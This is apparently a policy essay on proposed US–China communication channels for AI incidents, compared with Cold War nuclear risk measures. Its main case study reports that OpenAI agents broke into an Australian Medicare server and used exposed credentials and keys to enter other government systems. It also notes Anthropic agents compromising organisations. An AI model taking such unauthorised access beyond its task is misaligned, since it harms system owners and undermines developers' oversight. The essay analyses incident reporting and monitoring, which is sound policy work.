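Researchers have proposed answers to many of these questions. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend a permanent forum with four functions:

1. The two governments agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. They routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their domestic rules.
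3. They set procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. After an incident, they consult and review what happened.

The first function would supply the missing threshold, and the second would let officials get to know each other before an emergency. The fourth would make joint reviews routine. After the false alarm of November 1979, Washington and Moscow traded complaints instead.

In this design, a coordinating group would oversee several subgroups that bring together technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Industry needs to be included because companies build and run most advanced models and may notice a malfunction before officials do. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. They would use their existing defence channels for physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone colliding with a ship.

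Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some benefit in attending. But China cancelled meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It could protest in the same way by cancelling meetings of an AI forum with military subgroups.

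### A civilian channel for urgent messages

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a provisional proposal by Elmgren and Koh in the Logogram newsletter, starts with the defects of the existing lines between the two countries. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice. The people who answer the existing lines lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI incident, and the governments have no shared definitions or procedures for one. China has also left calls unanswered during political disputes, as it did after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision of 2001.

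They therefore propose a separate civilian channel, which they think political disputes would disrupt less easily than a military one. On the American side, the State Department would run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with developers of advanced models. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They also raise the idea of an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a State Department director and a CAISI deputy, much as the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy.

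The proposal defines an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised. This excludes a gradual decline in a model's reliability. The event must also endanger life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response.

Suppose, for example, that criminals steal an American model and use it to attack hospital networks in both countries. The developer tells CAISI, which establishes the technical facts. The State Department sends them to the Chinese foreign ministry on a form both sides have agreed in advance. The ministry passes the form to the Cyberspace Administration, whose specialists warn Chinese hospitals and send back what they find. Between emergencies, the two sides would exchange routine messages to keep the channel working, as the hotline's operators did every hour.

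Participation would be voluntary, and the channel would carry only technical facts. Elmgren and Koh want to exclude intelligence exchanges, arguments about who is to blame and incidents that are clearly the work of a hostile state. These limits would make it easier for both governments to join. But in the most dangerous cases, the victim would not yet know whether the other government had ordered the attack, and would urgently want to ask. The rules would have to allow that question, or officials might think they could not use the channel when they most needed it.

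The definition also leaves out some near misses. The false report about the cargo ship could have led American troops to board a Chinese vessel by force, but the senior analyst stopped the operation before it required any large-scale response. Under these rules, the United States would probably have had no incident to report. If American officers had asked Beijing about the ship while they still believed the chatbot, they would have revealed the planned operation, and Chinese officials would have denied the charge whether or not it was true.

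Elmgren and Koh expect Washington to worry that China would demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection against such demands is for both governments to fear the same accidents, and they see some signs that this is happening. Concern about Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic released only to a limited group, helped bring about an American executive order on advanced AI. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Neither country yet has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents, so officials might learn of an accident too late to warn anyone. Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel anyway, because those systems could take too long to develop.

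### A military line and limits on cyberattacks

In early September 2026, two participants in a US–China expert dialogue published proposals that deal more directly with war. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Xiao's center at Tsinghua have convened the dialogue since 2019. As AsiaOne reported, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's automated cyber defences could respond to suspicious activity on their own, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before either government understood what had happened.

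A government could use Jiang's hotline to tell its rival that an operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that officials were still investigating. The last message is valuable because officials can send it in the first minutes of an alarm, before they know the cause, though it would reassure the rival less than a full explanation.

Jiang and the American participant, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also want limits on what AI may do. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" jointly so that they cannot use the term for very different degrees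 of automation, which would remedy the main weakness of the Biden–Xi statement.

The limits could discourage governments from using the hotline. If both governments had promised that no AI system would start such an attack, a government whose system did so by accident could report it only by admitting that it had broken the promise, so it might prefer to stay silent. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt report of an accident would not count as a confession of wrongdoing.

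| | Risk and incident dialogue | Dedicated channel | Military hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh | Jiang |
| Which events | Those the two sides agree to define as incidents | Sudden events that need an urgent, large-scale response | Unusual AI operations that the other side could take for an attack |
| Who runs it | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups | The State Department and CAISI; the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration | The two armed forces |
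| What officials send | Routine information, and alerts under agreed procedures | Technical facts, voluntarily | Word that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or under investigation |

Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts that the existing military line is useful, wrote in January that Chinese officials wait for the top leaders to decide on a response, which can take days. A civilian channel would have the same problem. A specialist at the Cyberspace Administration could read an alert at once and start checking networks, but might still wait for permission to answer.

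### Chinese views of the channel

Some Chinese commentators distrust the American interest in talks. They said Washington asked for the AI discussions because it feared China was gaining the upper hand after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). Specialists have been more welcoming, but they want equal terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, but warns that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. That objection would also apply to a threshold set in Washington, which is a good reason to negotiate the definitions first, as Godek and Elmgren suggest.

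Chinese specialists differ over how many countries should take part. Cai thinks AI governance must include developing countries, not just a few technological powers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, argued in May that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would extend the Biden–Xi principle on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and turn it into detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. These positions are compatible with a two-country channel for emergencies, since a wider group could negotiate general rules separately.

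Xiao makes the most modest proposal. She points to an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand the newest systems but governments have the power to act in a crisis. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and let them develop into a more formal crisis channel. The two governments could name these contacts quickly, before they agree on what counts as an incident. Doing so would settle who receives a message, but not whether that person may reply. The governments could solve part of that problem by approving a few standard replies in advance, such as a confirmation that the message has arrived and that specialists are looking into it. A duty officer could then send these replies without asking the leadership.

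## How far the nuclear measures fit AI accidents

The hotline, the accidents agreement and the launch notices dealt with weapons that governments owned. American and Soviet officers guarded the warheads, ran the radars and could usually find out within minutes whether their own side had fired anything. But private companies build and run most advanced AI systems, so a government may not learn of an accident until a company or a foreign victim reports it.

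### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's task was to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model was working as an agent, able to run commands and choose its own next steps. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

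The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file there. OpenAI's models also used login details embedded in a public crime map to get into a New South Wales statistics bureau, and used an exposed key to download survey totals from Victoria's health department. OpenAI said the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

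OpenAI discovered all this only when it reviewed billions of earlier runs, after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September it e-mailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the e-mail.

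| Period | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June – 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 54 |
| 12 August – 10 September | OpenAI knew and told no Australian agency | 29 |
| 10 – 19 September | The notice made its way from a public inbox to the prime minister's office | 9 |

According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a full account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay looked worse because Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that Altman did not mention the breach.

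### The 1971 rules applied to it

The accidents agreement, read literally, would have required nothing, since no nuclear weapon was involved. A more useful reading adapts Article 2, replacing the possible detonation with a harmful act by an AI system and the risk of nuclear war with a risk of armed conflict. Even then, the United States would not have had to give notice, because Australia is an ally and an incident involving a statistics website created no risk of armed conflict. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A rule that applies only when there is a risk of war would miss most of the accidents from which governments could learn.

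Suppose the two governments had agreed to report any unauthorized entry by an AI system into each other's computers. The US government would have had to give the notice, but it could report only what OpenAI told it. OpenAI had nothing to report for up to 54 days, then chose to keep investigating for another 29. An American official could have met a requirement to notify "immediately" and still not sent the notice until September.

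Article 2 also requires the owner of a weapon to make it harmless. By August the agent's run had been over for weeks, so there was nothing left to stop. The remaining danger was the flaw in the Medicare server, which criminals could also have found and only Services Australia could repair. The victim therefore had to remove the danger, a job that falls mostly to the owner after a missile accident. This made the late notice more harmful than late notice of a bomb that had already broken up on the ice.

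Article 3 puts a duty on the government whose warning systems detect something. There is no sign that Services Australia noticed the intrusion in June, so it would not have known to ask about it.

The nuclear model would have helped most in September. A watch officer with an agreed form, like those at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, would have read the message in minutes and known whom to call. That could have saved most of the last nine days before the prime minister's office learned of the breach, or about a tenth of the total time since it happened. For nearly all the rest of that time, the company had the facts, whether or not it knew it had them.

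Sending the notice sooner would not have made it accurate. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, but Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials. If so, the first notice was wrong on an important point, because a thief can reuse a password. President Johnson's hotline message about the *Liberty* had a similar fault. The usual remedy is to send a warning at once, label it as provisional and correct it later, but the 1971 agreement did not require any follow-up.

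### If the server had been Chinese

The case would have been far more dangerous between rivals. Suppose the same agent breaks into a Chinese health ministry's server, and Chinese defenders notice within hours and trace the traffic to an American data center. Beijing asks Washington about it. American officials check with the intelligence agencies and the military, then reply that the United States did nothing. The reply is sincere but misleading, and eight weeks later an American company finds the break-in among its old test runs. Beijing would then have good reason to doubt the next American denial, even if it were true.

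During the Cold War, a government could normally vouch for its own missiles. A government asked about an AI incident should promise less at first. It could say that its own agencies were not responsible and that it is asking the companies.

The question would also speed up the search. OpenAI had to go through billions of runs because it did not know what it was looking for. If its engineers had been given a date, an hour and the server's address, they could probably have found the run much faster. The most useful message may therefore come from the victim, if somebody in Washington can get it to the right engineer the same night.

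Proving that the break-in was an accident would be harder. OpenAI could describe the test file its agent left, and Chinese investigators could look for it. That would show who had entered the server but not why, since a spy would know about the file too. In the earlier Bayes example, a message lowered suspicion because an innocent government could supply details that an attacker could not. Here the best such evidence would be the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, from the question about skin medicines to the break-in.

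A company could forge that record afterwards. To show that it hadn't, it could compute a short digital fingerprint of each log as the system writes it and deposit the fingerprint with an outside body. Changing even one character of the log would change the fingerprint, so investigators could later check that nobody had edited it. They still could not rule out that someone had staged the whole run as cover for spying.

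### The measures one at a time

Each nuclear measure depends differently on the company that runs the system.

| Measure | Who would detect the event | Who holds the facts | Time involved | Can the origin be shown? | What the sender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' link | The victim's network defenders | The developer, or the armed forces for a military system | Hours or days, while leaders decide how to respond | Poorly, since a leader can vouch only for his own agencies | The option of staying vague |
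| Incident reports | The developer, from its logs | The developer | Weeks or months if nobody watches the logs | Yes, if the developer shares its logs; the motive is harder | Reputation, and clues to what the model can do |
| Advance notices | The sender, who planned the event | The developer | Days or weeks ahead | Yes, if the activity matches the notice | Test schedules and commercial plans |
| Safeguards pledge | An outside inspector | The developer | No deadline | Does not arise | The freedom to cut corners |

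**The leaders' link.** A direct line is only as useful as the information available to the leader using it. Johnson could explain his aircraft to Moscow in 1967 partly because Israel had admitted half an hour earlier that it had attacked the *Liberty*. To explain an AI incident, a president would need an equally quick answer from a company. Washington has power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026, a week before the Medicare breach, it sent Anthropic an export control order covering a model released three days earlier, and Anthropic withdrew the model. But officials could not learn from such an order what an unreleased model did overnight. For that, they would need a named contact at each large developer who answers at any hour and can search the logs.

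**Incident reports.** Reports under the 1971 agreement depended on a government's willingness to admit a fault. Reports on AI also depend on a company's willingness to do so. In the Australian case, OpenAI applied its own criterion for disclosure and judged that the visit to the health institute did not meet it because the visit "seemed consistent with public access". The institute did not hear from the company until 24 September, two weeks after Services Australia did. Washington and Moscow had the same discretion under the accidents agreement, but a company also has to consider its customers and its lawyers' advice.

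Some simple algebra shows what it would take to make reporting pay. Suppose a company loses *C* by reporting an incident, in lost business and legal trouble. If it stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability *p*, and the company then loses *C* plus a penalty *F* for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper if

*C* < *p*(*C* + *F*), or *F* > *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If an incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than nine times the cost of reporting it, while at 50% it only has to exceed that cost. Regulators can therefore use smaller fines if outsiders have a good chance of finding incidents. The formula leaves out conscience and concern for reputation, and OpenAI did report a breach that Australia had apparently missed.

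Australia wants a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents quickly, including what ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as "misaligned behavior", when a model acts against its developers' intentions. An official review also suggested making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. This offence could discourage reporting, since a report might become evidence for a prosecution. The government could reduce that risk by treating companies more leniently if they report promptly.

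Advance notices of missile launches worked because a missile test is planned, visible and easy to match with an announcement. The AI accidents that matter most are unplanned. OpenAI could not have announced a break-in it did not intend, but it could have announced that it would run agents on the open internet during certain weeks and from certain addresses. A foreign defender who saw strange traffic would then have known whom to ask. But a spy agency could use such notices as cover, and competitors would learn when a company was testing. OpenAI has since taken a simpler approach in research environments of this kind. It now blocks live internet access and gives its models stored copies of web pages, which leaves much less to announce.

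Notices would fit military exercises better. An armed force that plans to send a fleet of autonomous drones near a rival's coast knows the dates and area in advance, and could announce them much as it already announces live firing.

**The safeguards pledge.** Article 1 of the accidents agreement covered weapons under each government's control. The same wording applied to AI would leave out nearly everything that worried Australia. An AI pledge would have to cover companies and the models they are still training, since the Medicare agent was never a public product. It would also fit the two countries unevenly, because Chinese developers release almost all their models for anyone to download and modify, and users can then remove the safeguards. Beijing could promise to regulate the developers, but neither the government nor the developers would control the downloaded copies.

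Article 1 also left each government to judge its own safeguards. OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. That may well be true, but outsiders can't rely on the claim without testing the system.

### Proposals from 2021 and 2023

Researchers were adapting Cold War measures to AI before either government showed much interest. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would agree on how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near each other's forces, and officers would have a way to discuss what went wrong.

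This proposal fits the nuclear pattern much better than a rule about commercial models would, because armed forces own the drones and a collision happens at a known place, often in view of both sides. The proposal would have done nothing about an agent searching for medical statistics. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022, and in February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Dozens of governments endorsed it, but China did not. Like Article 1, the declaration is a promise about each country's own conduct, and it does not set up incident reports. The memorandum on military crisis communications that Trump and Xi promised in September 2026 could come closer to Horowitz's idea, depending on its terms.

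The second proposal, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered the large general-purpose models that had just become famous. In it, Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues summarized a workshop and discussed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of each model, labels showing where content came from, joint exercises to find a model's weaknesses, and shared test data. They noted that most developers were private, so companies would have to carry out many of these measures alongside governments.

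Progress since then has been uneven. Large developers commonly publish descriptions of their models' risks, and several governments have set up institutes to test the models. In November 2024 those institutes formed an international network without China. The nearest thing to a crisis hotline is the incident channel of September 2026, which still has no published rules. Incident sharing has fallen furthest short of what its supporters intended. For example, when OpenAI, one of the two hosts of the 2023 workshop, reported a breach of a government server three years later, it sent the report to a public inbox.

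### Is a channel between governments pointless?

Supporters of an incident channel worry mainly that one country will mistake an accident for an attack. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Sara Al-Sayed (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists describes how a laboratory's carelessness could let an AI agent get into a rival's power grid or hospitals, or into the communications systems that carry both ordinary military traffic and nuclear orders. Al-Sayed also points out that the 2022 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. Chinese or American officials who mistook an accident for an attack could become very frightened without suspecting a missile launch.

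A channel costs little compared with that danger. The hotline's cipher machines cost about $1,000 each, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have exchanged thousands of messages a year with small staffs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before they need it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who see room for agreed crisis procedures and for work on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, even though the two countries distrust each other and compete fiercely over AI.

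Al-Sayed agrees that settling on short, standard messages would force officials to work out technical and organizational questions they might otherwise put off. But she calls the nuclear model "pointless" unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them to account. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carried news of what governments had done. By contrast, Washington encourages AI companies to share their models voluntarily and has little independent means of testing or monitoring them. Some of the recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. She also fears that a channel between governments would distract attention from the companies responsible for the failures.

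The Medicare dates support her main point. For 83 of the 92 days, no government had anything to send. The problem was not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organizations, but it had not named them by late September, as Smalley and Greig note. If one of them were Chinese, a channel between governments would not help that organization until Anthropic identified it.

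A channel could still help with military AI even if nobody regulated the companies, because a government that runs a system can find out what it did. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese cargo ship, for example, came from inside the American armed forces. A channel would also let a victim ask a question, which could prompt a company to search its logs. The US government could often get an answer from a large American developer by telephone, since the developer would hardly want to cause a crisis with China. A legal duty to answer would be more dependable, particularly if the honest answer were embarrassing.

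A law that only required prompt reports could have shortened the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the breach, but not the 54 days before that. To shorten that earlier period, regulators would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run, including agents in training, and this would have helped Australia more than any hotline.

Al-Sayed's worry about accountability applies less between rivals than between allies. Australia can threaten OpenAI with fines because the company wants to do business there. China lacks that leverage because OpenAI does not offer its products in China. If an American company's AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital, China would have to take the matter up with the US government. That government would then be answering for the company's mistake, which would give it a good reason to regulate the company.

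EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the channel as covering serious incidents that involve each country's models, which would include models owned by companies. If both governments intend that scope, each will need rules requiring its companies to report incidents in time.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

A government can also help its rival prevent accidents, as American officials did when they told Moscow about coded locks. Bessent has said that Washington and Beijing will exchange methods for testing advanced models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It proposes regular meetings of technical experts, limited to a few risks that both sides recognize: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons,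 and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways to test models before release and to keep them under control.

They insist that this should not be a negotiation. Each side would adopt safeguards out of self-interest rather than in return for concessions, so neither would need to inspect the other. They cite the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control over nuclear weapons as an example. As they see it, the two leaders negotiated when to announce the policy but not the policy itself. They would keep chip export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's preference for open models off the agenda. In July they thought that even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later, the two governments agreed on an incident channel but have yet to announce any red lines.

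The obvious objection is that making a model safer may also make it better, whereas a lock on a warhead does not increase its explosive power. MacCarthy and Schonander's list of methods includes alignment, which they describe as ensuring that public models do what their users intend. A model that does so is easier to sell and easier to use in a weapon. Tests carry a different risk, because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a pathogen may point to the dangerous steps.

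Sharing some methods reveals much less. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said it was replacing live internet access with stored pages and adding alarms that call staff. A Chinese engineer can copy both ideas without learning anything important about OpenAI's models. Governments could start by sharing containment methods, monitoring methods and incident-reporting forms, and leave out the most sensitive test questions. Ding's study of nuclear safeguards suggests that experts would need to know each other well before they could pass on anything more complicated.

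Kennedy's officials could decide what to reveal about the locks on nuclear weapons because government laboratories had designed them. AI companies now hold most of the methods that matter, and they may treat some of them as trade secrets. An American delegation would have little to teach without company engineers, but if it included them, it would have to stop competitors from learning each other's plans.

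The exchange could fail before it reached any of these problems if the governments sent the wrong people. At the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent a technical team, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion turned to politics and trade. They recommend that the United States send senior officials and technical experts together, so that its delegation can match whoever China sends.
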